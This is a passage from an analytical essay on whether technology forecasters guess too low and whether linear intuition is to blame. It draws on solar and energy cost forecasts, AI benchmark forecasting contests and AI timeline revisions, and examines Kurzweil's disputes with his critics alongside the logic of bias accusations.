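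The linear productivity growth that Philippon describes is compatible with decades of exponential growth in computing, which is only one of many things that affect productivity. If each doubling of computing power raised productivity by the same amount, steady doubling would make productivity grow linearly. A forecaster could then expect computers to become a thousand times more powerful in twenty years and productivity to rise no faster than before. The growth in computing power would not be a reason to raise the productivity forecast, which depends on how much the economy gains from each doubling.

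## Whether forecasters of technology err on the low side, and why

The fourth premise of the argument from linear intuition is that a critic's forecast is low because the critic extended a straight line. Records of old forecasts can show whether technology forecasters guess too low, but they are much less useful for finding out why, because most forecasters publish little more than a number. Someone whose number was too low may have extended a straight line, or may instead have assumed exponential growth at too slow a rate, expected a barrier, doubted that the measure would capture the progress, or picked a figure that wouldn't sound foolish.

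### Flat forecasts for solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, has one of the most criticised forecasting records. According to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace, the agency predicted in its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, but the actual figure was 50.

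In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey explains that the main scenario in the IEA's later outlooks wrongly kept annual installations at the current level for decades. When installations rose the next year, the agency raised the starting point and again assumed they would stay flat. Adding the same capacity every year makes total capacity grow in a straight line, so Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* reasonably calls the assumption linear.

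But the line came out of a large computer model of energy markets, so it is poor evidence about anyone's intuition. Koomey infers that the IEA treated government policy as the main driver of solar power, and perhaps the only one. If policy stays the same, nothing in such a model makes the market grow. Koomey also suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on the share of wind and solar power. He and his colleagues once found three layers of such limits in an American government model, which kept wind power out even when they added high carbon taxes.

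Koomey's main objection is that the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world has installed 500 gigawatts and adds 100 a year for two decades, cumulative production grows fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings, and costs fall by 40 to 49 percent. Such a fall would be expected to increase demand for panels. Leaving this out is a serious mistake in the scenario, but a lesson on compounding wouldn't correct it, because the model needs to include the effect of falling costs.

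The IEA defends its outlooks by stating on its *World Energy Outlook* web page that there is "no long-term IEA forecast for the energy sector", only scenarios that explore different choices. That is a fair answer for the outlooks, but the agency's shorter-range market reports do contain forecasts, and these were low too. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* shows that after a record 153 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 2015, the agency expected 148, 134 and 131 gigawatts in the next three years.

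Those figures add up to 413 gigawatts, while repeating the 2015 figure three times gives 459. The IEA's forecast for total capacity was therefore below the straight line, and linear extrapolation would have been more accurate. The forecasters must have expected something to slow the market down.

In another case, the IEA identified a real obstacle but overestimated its effect. In May 2020 it expected the pandemic to hit renewable energy badly. According to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*, the damage was mostly over after the first quarter, and a year later the agency had raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40 percent.

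Critics have also suggested that forecasts are biased in favour of the fossil fuel industry, an explanation that does not depend on linear intuition. Teske (2020), in *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000-2020*, finds signs of a consistent bias towards futures that disturb the industry as little as possible. Auke Hoekstra, who drew the best-known chart of the solar projections, doubts that the established energy companies manipulated them, but his view does not depend on linear intuition either.

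The agency's other projections can help to choose between these explanations, because a forecaster who generally underestimates growth should rarely guess too high. *Hits and Misses* (Pielke, 2025) discusses a review by Gabriel Lopez and colleagues that compares the outlooks of 1993 to 2022 with what happened. Total energy demand rose almost in a straight line, and the projections were close. The outlooks of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in coal power, which the agency had cut substantially by 2010. Nuclear power also fell short of the scenarios, but this is weaker evidence because those scenarios were worked out backwards from a climate goal. A model biased towards established fuels would give figures that were too high for coal and too low for solar. So would a model built on the assumptions that the coal boom of the time would last and that solar power was a product of subsidies.

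The IEA's latest solar forecast again looks flat. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that the agency expects 3,600 gigawatts of new capacity between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 a year. Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, writing in pv magazine, put installations in 2024 at 593 gigawatts and expected the market to reach 1,000 a year between 2025 and 2030. But the IEA may have good reason to expect little growth this time. Kizhakedath (2026), in *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*, reports a 55 percent fall in solar installations in China, by far the largest market, and Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* describes a worldwide dip in new renewable capacity as a whole.

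Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* had already argued that solar deployment probably has few doublings left, because other developing countries are too small to make up for a slower China, although installations are unlikely to have peaked. Anyone who dismisses the new forecast as another straight line has to answer the point about China.

### Costs that fell faster than the formulas

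Energy costs allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can compare experts' forecasts with those from formulas that are exponential by construction. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues collected experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies, used simple models to generate forecasts from the same periods, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

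The models used either Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, or Moore's law, which the researchers use to mean that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The models' forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts were, and the models' ranges contained the actual costs more often. This is good evidence that the experts expected too little progress, and that extending the exponential trend would have made their forecasts more accurate.

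However, all the methods, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Costs fell faster than past trends suggested. The models use formulas rather than intuition, so linear intuition cannot explain all of the error.

Linear extrapolation also errs in the opposite direction here. Suppose a solar panel cost $125 last year and costs $100 now. Someone who extends the straight line subtracts another $25 a year and expects free panels in four years. If the price keeps falling by 20 percent a year, it will be $41. An expert who forecasts $70 expects less progress than the exponential does, and much less than the straight line. As with the falling series that Timmers and Wagenaar gave their students, a straight line drawn through the prices can't produce this kind of error. (The expert could still have drawn a straight line for production, on which the price depends,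 and so underestimated how quickly experience would accumulate.)

Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, suggests that experts are being cautious. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, Gambhir says they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80 percent in ten years, even though solar costs already have. This seems plausible, but it is an observation, not a measurement. If it is right, experts' private forecasts may be more accurate than their published ones.

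Some experts may also have had sound reasons to expect costs to fall more slowly. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on efficiency as things that could stop a learning curve. In early 2021 solar prices rose a little because polysilicon, the main material in most panels, had become much more expensive.

Some evidence suggests that experts know more than their cost forecasts show. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much customers need it adapted to each site. They then used past technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the estimated ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Experts do badly when asked directly for a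 future cost, so they may understand the technology but go wrong when turning that understanding into a number, much as many of Said and Fischer's participants recognised a curve but didn't forecast along it.

This part of the cost research supports the idea of a bias most strongly, but it doesn't show that the error comes from linear thinking. The six cases are also not all independent. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of Meng's co-authors, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers a particular period and related technologies. A few common causes, such as cheap Chinese manufacturing, could have thrown off many of the forecasts at once.

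### A mathematics score that jumped in a day

Forecasters of AI have made some large underestimates. In August 2021, Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of the problems on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

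The forecasters also guessed too low on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where they predicted 57 percent and the result was about 68. Their forecasts were a little too low for recognising actions in videos, and too high for recognising images altered to fool the model.

The forecasters expected scores on MATH to grow roughly exponentially, but they badly underestimated the rate. They predicted 21, 31 and 52 percent for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Multiplying the 2021 score by 1.66 every year gives almost the same numbers (11 percent in 2022, then 19, 32 and 52), while repeating the first year's gain would have led to only 30 percent in 2025. At the time, Steinhardt found even these forecasts surprisingly high.

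Progress was less smooth than even that description suggests. The record stood at about 7 percent until the day the forecasts came due, when a team published the 50.3 percent result. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. No curve fitted to earlier scores, whether linear or exponential, would have predicted a sevenfold jump that day. The forecasters needed to allow for a wider range of outcomes.

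Part of the problem may have been the contest website, which limited how wide a range forecasters could give. One participant later suspected that displaying the current scores also led uninformed forecasters to predict lower ones. But the website can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt separately paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety, which worked without those limits, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

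A year later the results were more mixed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the public forecasting platform Metaculus had done well, but the professional forecasters in the original contest were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two already published methods would give 74.2. The forecasters seem not to have kept up with the literature, so linear extrapolation isn't needed to explain their error.

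Steinhardt's own forecasts were close, and he had written down his reasons beforehand, so he could check those too. For MATH, he had listed several likely sources of improvement and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. With a record like this, a forecaster can find the cause of an error instead of guessing at it. Unfortunately, this record comes from one forecaster who was roughly right, and the people who were badly wrong left much less to examine.

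### Too low on AI, too high on hydrogen

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, in which 169 people forecast questions about AI, climate technology and various dangers. Some were specialists and others superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. When the institute published its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

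The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI. On average, the specialists had given a probability of 24.6 percent to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the superforecasters had given 9.7 percent. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely.

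By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and the specialists expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

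People who habitually extend straight lines should not make forecasts that are 32 or 60 times too high. The superforecasters whose AI forecasts were far too low could evidently imagine rapid growth elsewhere. Perhaps they believed the companies' plans for carbon capture and distrusted those for AI, though the scores alone don't show this. The comparison is less direct for the specialists, because each topic had different ones.

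Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

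The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a three-year panel that repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed. Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, so these answers show that the experts disagree but not whether their forecasts are wrong.

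They are also easy to misread. The institute revised its report after a reader pointed out an error involving a question whose answer depended on other people's judgment. A low answer to such a question may reflect what someone expects others to think. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecaster name and so an interested party, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a summary of a later round made its forecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did.

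### What forecasters wrote down

The most useful evidence of how forecasters reason comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Some explained their answers, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these explanations with the results.

| Quantity | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
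| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the main national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

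The forecasts for revenue were too low by almost half, for fairly clear reasons. Many of the 33 people who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which is exponential growth. The survey's starting figure, OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, was also out of date. But even tripling the true figure for the end of the year, $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. These forecasters needed a higher growth rate, and an explanation of compound growth would not have helped them.

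Some respondents did not extend the existing trend on Cybench and mentioned that the test was hard. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that a model could carry out real cyberattacks and bring the company under more scrutiny. This second group was wrong about what companies would report, but could have expected as much progress as happened.

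Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but OpenAI's rules also allowed a high rating if a model gave enough help to people with basic training, and that is what happened.

Some forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench because they assumed non-linear progress. They expected scores to rise quickly along the steep part of an S-shaped curve until they neared the maximum.

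Epoch AI could read only a few dozen explanations, and the people who gave them may have thought harder than the rest. The respondents were also unusual, since the organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their view of AI was about as exponential as one could find, yet their revenue forecasts were still far too low.

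### Forecasters who expect acceleration

If linear intuition is the usual cause of low forecasts, people who reason exponentially should mostly avoid them. Sometimes they do, but forecast too much progress instead. In his 2003 reply to Watson, Kurzweil predicted that a drug letting people eat freely without gaining weight would be available within ten years, and none was on sale by then. One missed date proves little about Kurzweil's record, but a more recent group has published enough numbers for a proper comparison.

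The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until progress becomes explosive, in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, already had a good reputation for such scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 scenario as reading, years later, like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

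The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching a yearly rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

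The project's forecasts have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made the dates slightly earlier when it added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

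The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. They revised their forecast mainly because METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. From this they estimated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the version of their August model with the fastest progress had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

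These forecasters had built acceleration into their model, so linear intuition can't explain why the speed-up surprised them. They had the wrong figure for how much AI already contributed to research, the same quantity they had marked down in December. (The revision doesn't prove that their earlier dates were wrong, since the milestone still lies in the future. It shows what they now think of those dates.)

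The November update also shows that a linear forecast can predict faster progress than an exponential one. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rise in AI models' "research taste" (their judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line and got a date in 2027. They extended AI researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them along an exponential and got the middle of 2028. The linear forecast was earlier because it used a different measure, from a recent period of fast progress.

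### A study that could separate the reasons

Of the forecasts described here, only those in Epoch AI's survey and Steinhardt's second review come with written reasons that someone has compared with the outcomes. Koomey worked backwards from the IEA's published scenarios to the assumptions behind them, which is reasonable but indirect. Meng and colleagues measured the experts' accuracy but not their reasoning. The participants in the 2022 tournament wrote arguments to persuade one another, so researchers could classify the reasons they gave for each low forecast. But people don't always know or admit why they chose a number, and an experiment could test their explanations.

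*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The records would show which of the three forecast too low. To find out why, the organisers would need to add a few questions and some random assignment.

| Reason for a low forecast | What would reveal it | What would correct it |
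|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Equal gains between forecast dates, which turn into growing gains after a lesson on compounding | The lesson |
| Exponential growth at too low a rate | Equal percentage gains between dates | Better evidence about the rate |
| Expected barrier | A named obstacle, and forecasts that flatten when it is due | Evidence about the obstacle |
| Doubt about the measure | A higher forecast for what the technology can do than for the published figure | A better measure or a clearer question |
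| Caution | A higher forecast when nobody will see the forecaster's name | Anonymity and payment for accuracy |

The organisers should choose the quantities at random from a large collection of technology measures, so that the sample includes technologies that stall as well as ones that take off. Choosing only famous surprises such as solar power would guarantee that most forecasts looked too low. Each participant would see the past data, make forecasts for three dates, and write down the expected growth rate and anything likely to change it. Half would know that the organisers planned to publish each forecast with the participant's name.

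One randomly chosen group of participants would then get a short lesson on compounding, with the past growth rate carried forward to each date. A second group would read only that forecasters of technology often guess too low, and a third would read something irrelevant. All three groups would then have a chance to revise their forecasts. The second group matters because almost any hint that forecasts are too low will lead some people to raise them. If the lesson works only as a hint, the first two groups should change their forecasts by about the same amount.

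If linear intuition is the main cause, most of the low forecasts will show equal gains between dates, and the lesson will make those forecasts more accurate than the hint did. People who had written down a growth rate and compounded it correctly should hardly change their forecasts after the lesson. If people who had named a barrier also raised their forecasts, although the lesson contained nothing about that barrier, the lesson would have led them to discount a reason that might have been good.

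## When the charge of bias protects a forecast from being tested

Knowing that intuition can be linear helps people find mistakes in a forecast. It also gives them an easy way to dismiss anyone who expects slower growth, without finding out their reasons.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that instead of refuting your opponents, you can assume they are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism and objected that you have to show that people are wrong before you explain why they are. If Lewis works out that he has a large bank balance, others have to check his sum, rather than study his psychology, to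 find out whether this is wishful thinking.

Philosophers call the general mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from the genetic fallacy. But a belief's origin is sometimes relevant. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking the wall is red, though you gain no reason for thinking it is any other colour. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater.

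The charge of bias works like a debunking argument. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives the general form: a person holds a belief because of some process, the process doesn't track the truth, and so the belief is unjustified. Here the process is linear extrapolation, which is sometimes the better method. For American COVID-19 cases in mid-April 2020, it was more accurate than exponential extrapolation. It goes badly wrong when exponential growth continues for long enough, so anyone who calls it unreliable for a particular forecast is assuming that the growth will continue. The argument is circular if the forecast's critic disputes that assumption.

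The origin of a belief matters most when we have only someone's word to go on. Suppose you think a technology has a 30 percent chance of arriving within 25 years, and an expert says that it won't. You believe that such experts say "no" 90 percent of the time when a technology fails to arrive, and 30 percent of the time when it does arrive. By Bayes' theorem, your estimate should fall to

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5 percent

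Then you learn that this expert extends a straight line for every technology and would have said "no" 90 percent of the time in either case. That makes the answer useless as evidence, so your estimate goes back up to 30 percent. It doesn't go any higher, because discrediting the expert only returns you to what you believed before you heard the answer. If the expert also mentioned a shortage of some essential material, you still have to find out whether the shortage is real.

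### Answers that fit every critic

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be refutable by some possible observation. He complained that followers of Marx and Freud could explain any event, and could even explain their critics, who supposedly rejected the theory because of their class interest or their repressions. Such a reply is an immunizing move, meaning that it keeps a claim safe from any evidence that could count against it. Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman take this further in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), distinguishing between arguments that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief and features of the belief itself that protect it.

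The claim that intuition is linear can protect a forecast from being tested. In an interview held by the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil says that linear prediction is "hard-wired in our brains" and that "even sophisticated scientists will use their intuition, which is linear". If his view of technology includes this claim, he should expect distinguished scientists to reject the view. Their criticism can't confirm the view, though it may seem to, because they would also reject it if it were false.

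Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, warned in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) that people who learn about biases tend to look for them in arguments they already dislike. He calls an argument that can discount any conclusion a "fully general counterargument". The charge of linear thinking comes close to being one, since you can make it against anyone whose forecast is lower than yours. Other biases can be used in the same way. One web page is titled *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, which attributes the critics' views to bias before the reader has seen any of their arguments.

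An exponential forecast can still be tested if it has a date. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, and Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029". He deserves credit for committing to a date. But for decades before such a date, people can test the forecast only by examining the reasons for it, and a reply that dismisses every critic stops them from doing so.

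Vague wording can also protect a forecast once its date arrives. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into our clothing and surroundings, and argues that he could still defend it as technically correct. Small computers had spread into phones and household objects by then. But he also predicted that images would be written directly onto our retinas. That part is much harder to reinterpret, and it had not become a normal way of using a computer by 2010.

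### Tuomi and the record of computing

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the evidence for exponential growth itself. He argued that computer chips had not improved as regularly as people believe, and that people had kept changing the law's definition. Gordon Moore wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Many writers say 18 months. Over twenty years, doubling every year gives a millionfold increase, while doubling every two years gives about a thousandfold, so people can make a law with an adjustable doubling time fit almost any result. In 2003 Tuomi extended his criticism to Kurzweil's claim that computing had accelerated throughout the twentieth century.

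Kurzweil answered mainly with data. The computer he had used at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions a second. He had recently paid $2,000 for one that ran a billion. If the old machine cost $4 million, a dollar bought eight million times as much computing after 36 years, or 23 doublings of about 19 months each.

These figures prove that computing improved enormously, which Tuomi hadn't denied. He had questioned whether the growth was regular, and data from two machines can show only an average rate. Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines is much better evidence on that point. Still, the comparison was the right kind of argument. It didn't need a theory about how Tuomi thinks, and anyone who doubted it could look up the prices and speeds and add the machines in between.

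### Shapiro, accused of linear thinking

Kevin Shapiro, a neuroscience researcher, reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for the magazine Commentary in December 2005. He wrote that the law of accelerating returns did not seem to apply to our basic understanding of cognition, and that better brain scans had not yet brought vastly more knowledge of the brain. Kurzweil replied in a letter to the magazine that Shapiro "consistently displays linear thinking in his own prognostications".

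But Shapiro's statements describe what brain scanning had achieved so far and don't project a linear trend. They concern understanding of the brain, while Kurzweil answered that the quantity and precision of information about it were doubling every year. Shapiro accepted this for the sake of argument but objected that twice as much data doesn't mean twice as much understanding. Accusing him of linear thinking can't help settle that disagreement.

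The rest of Kurzweil's letter gives readers more to examine. He points out that scientists needed fifteen years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence SARS. He also argues that the brain is simpler than it looks, because the human genome, when compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the rules for building the brain must be fairly simple.

Shapiro replied that sequencing had sped up because of one invention, an automated method of copying DNA, not an exponential law. Comparing two viruses can't show whether he was right, since either a single jump or steady growth could have produced the roughly 180-fold improvement. Later figures favour Kurzweil. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to just over $1,000 in 2015, over several generations of machines. Shapiro also said that this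 kind of knowledge was hard to turn into treatments, and falling sequencing costs don't refute that.

Kurzweil was also the better judge of a Google program that learned to translate Arabic from large collections of text. Shapiro dismissed it because it scored about 0.52 on a scale where 1 equalled a human translation, and because it could not represent grammatical rules. Systems that learn from text now translate and write fluently. Shapiro had judged a young method by its performance at the time, which is close to the mistake Kurzweil accused him of. Yearly scores for the same program would have shown this more convincingly.

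Shapiro ended by praising Kurzweil's predictions for being "time-specific", and said that people could judge them in about 25 years.

### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough to bring human-level AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought researchers were unlikely to achieve any of these in time.

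Allen and Greaves call their main reason the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Breakthroughs in understanding the brain also come irregularly and can't be scheduled. Their argument is that each advance makes the next one harder, not that progress will be linear. Kurzweil could answer it by showing either that understanding of the brain was accelerating anyway or that AI didn't depend on it.

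*Kurzweil responds* (2011) begins with the complaint that Allen "has not actually read the book", since the article cites only the 2001 essay. (Modis, whose criticism comes next, admits that he stopped reading the same book at around page 150.) The complaint is fair if the book answers the objections, but the answers still have to be good.

His strongest evidence concerned software. A report by US presidential science advisers described a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a speedup of about 1,000 times and better algorithms for about 43,000 times, which together make a 43-millionfold improvement. One benchmark can't represent all software, but it shows that software doesn't always improve more slowly than hardware. It isn't evidence of how quickly scientists come to understand the brain.

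For that, Kurzweil again relied on the small size of the genome. But a short set of instructions can take a very long time to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. The size of the genome suggests that the brain can be understood, but gives little idea of when.

Kurzweil also thought he had been misread. *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* quotes him denying that he wants to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. This narrows the dispute, because both sides then agree that his approach requires a good deal of neuroscience.

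Finally, according to Honan, Kurzweil put Allen's objections down to "scientist's pessimism", the absorption in current problems that he had already blamed for other low forecasts. This explanation fits these two poorly, though it may be true of many researchers. Neither was a neuroscientist struggling with the next experiment, and both had taken a long view of the field and come to a different conclusion. Kurzweil handles a similar disagreement better in *Planning A Head*, a reply to Scientific American. He attributes it mainly to a different time frame, then explains that he expects acceleration because each stage of technology creates better tools for the next.

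Events since 2011 have supported Kurzweil's forecast more than his critics' objections, but they haven't supported his account of how it would come true. AI systems now solve Olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal standard. Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software". Developers have made much progress without that understanding, and without reverse-engineering the brain as Kurzweil expected, by training large networks on enormous amounts of data. Discussing linear intuition would not have shown either side that this was possible.

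The neuroscientist David Linden defended a linear view more openly than any other critic. In Boing Boing (2011), he agreed that data about genes and the brain were accumulating very fast, but argued that the important insights had come from "stubbornly linear small science". Accusing him of thinking linearly would only repeat his conclusion. A better objection is that he gives no unit for insight, so nobody can check whether it has grown linearly. Kurzweil's "years of progress" have the same weakness.

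### Modis and the straight line on logarithmic paper

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis turns the charge of linear thinking against Kurzweil. He notes that Kurzweil criticises people for extending straight lines and then "does the very same thing on logarithmic paper". This is partly fair, since a straight line on a logarithmic axis needs as much justification as any other. Kurzweil does offer a justification in his argument about better tools, so the question is whether that argument is good enough for the period he wants to forecast.

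Modis also objected to Kurzweil's data, and no theory of intuition could answer that objection. Kurzweil's book opens with graphs of milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the Internet, which seem to arrive faster and faster. Kurzweil presented the data as the work of 15 independent sources. Modis, who had compiled the data, says that two of his 14 lists were not independent of the others. The fifteenth was an average of 13 earlier lists, so it added no new evidence.

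In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) then worked out what the milestones would imply if their acceleration continued. After the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, the next equally important milestone was due in 2009 and the one after that in 2015. By 2022 there would be one every six days. Milestones did not arrive at anything like this rate, which shows that a curve can fit billions of years of history and still give a badly wrong forecast for the next twenty. This doesn't refute Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, which depends mostly on computing power.

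By Modis's account, Kurzweil replies with his argument about successor technologies and expects growth as a whole to level off only after the singularity. Modis answers that the S-curves of the individual technologies together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. They are now arguing entirely about mechanism, which is better than arguing about anyone's intuition. But neither view can be tested until someone names a quantity and a date, because Kurzweil can always expect another successor and Modis can always expect a higher ceiling.

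### Brooks on "exponentialism"

Sceptics of exponential forecasts also accuse others of bias. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that many people suffer from "exponentialism", and he supports the charge with an example instead of only naming the bias. The memory in a $400 iPod rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, close to doubling every year. If it had kept doubling every year, $400 would have bought 160,000 gigabytes in 2017. Apple's best phone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400.

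Brooks explains that once an iPod could hold anyone's entire music collection, there was little reason to add more memory. He concludes that exponential growth can end because of a physical limit or because nobody wants to pay for more, and that some trends were never exponential.

The best answer to Brooks is that he chose a poor measure of the technology, because a music player's capacity depends on how much music people own. Storage in general kept getting cheaper. In 2017, $400 bought a desktop hard disk of about 10,000 gigabytes, more than sixty times the capacity of the 2007 iPod. Kurzweil usually extrapolates what a fixed sum of money buys, and by that measure growth continued but slowed, with about six doublings in ten years rather than ten doublings.

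If iPod memory in Brooks's example stopped growing because buyers had enough, then someone who expects AI to follow the same course should look for signs that developers or customers have enough computing power. So far, developers have kept paying for more because it has kept improving their models. The outcome of one trend can't show whether another will continue.

In January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them publicly every year since. People who disagree with him can therefore point to the predictions that failed instead of speculating about why he is a sceptic.

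### Four conditions for a fair appeal to the bias

These exchanges suggest when it is reasonable to tell critics that they are thinking linearly:

1. The advocate states which quantity is growing, how fast, and until what date.
2. Something besides the past curve supports the growth continuing until then, such as a contract, a known mechanism or a successor technology that already works.
3. The critic's reasoning, or a set of forecasts for several dates, shows a linear extrapolation.
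4. The advocate says what result would count against the forecast.

An advocate who can't meet the third condition may still have an excellent forecast. They would do better to drop the remark about intuition and defend the forecast directly.

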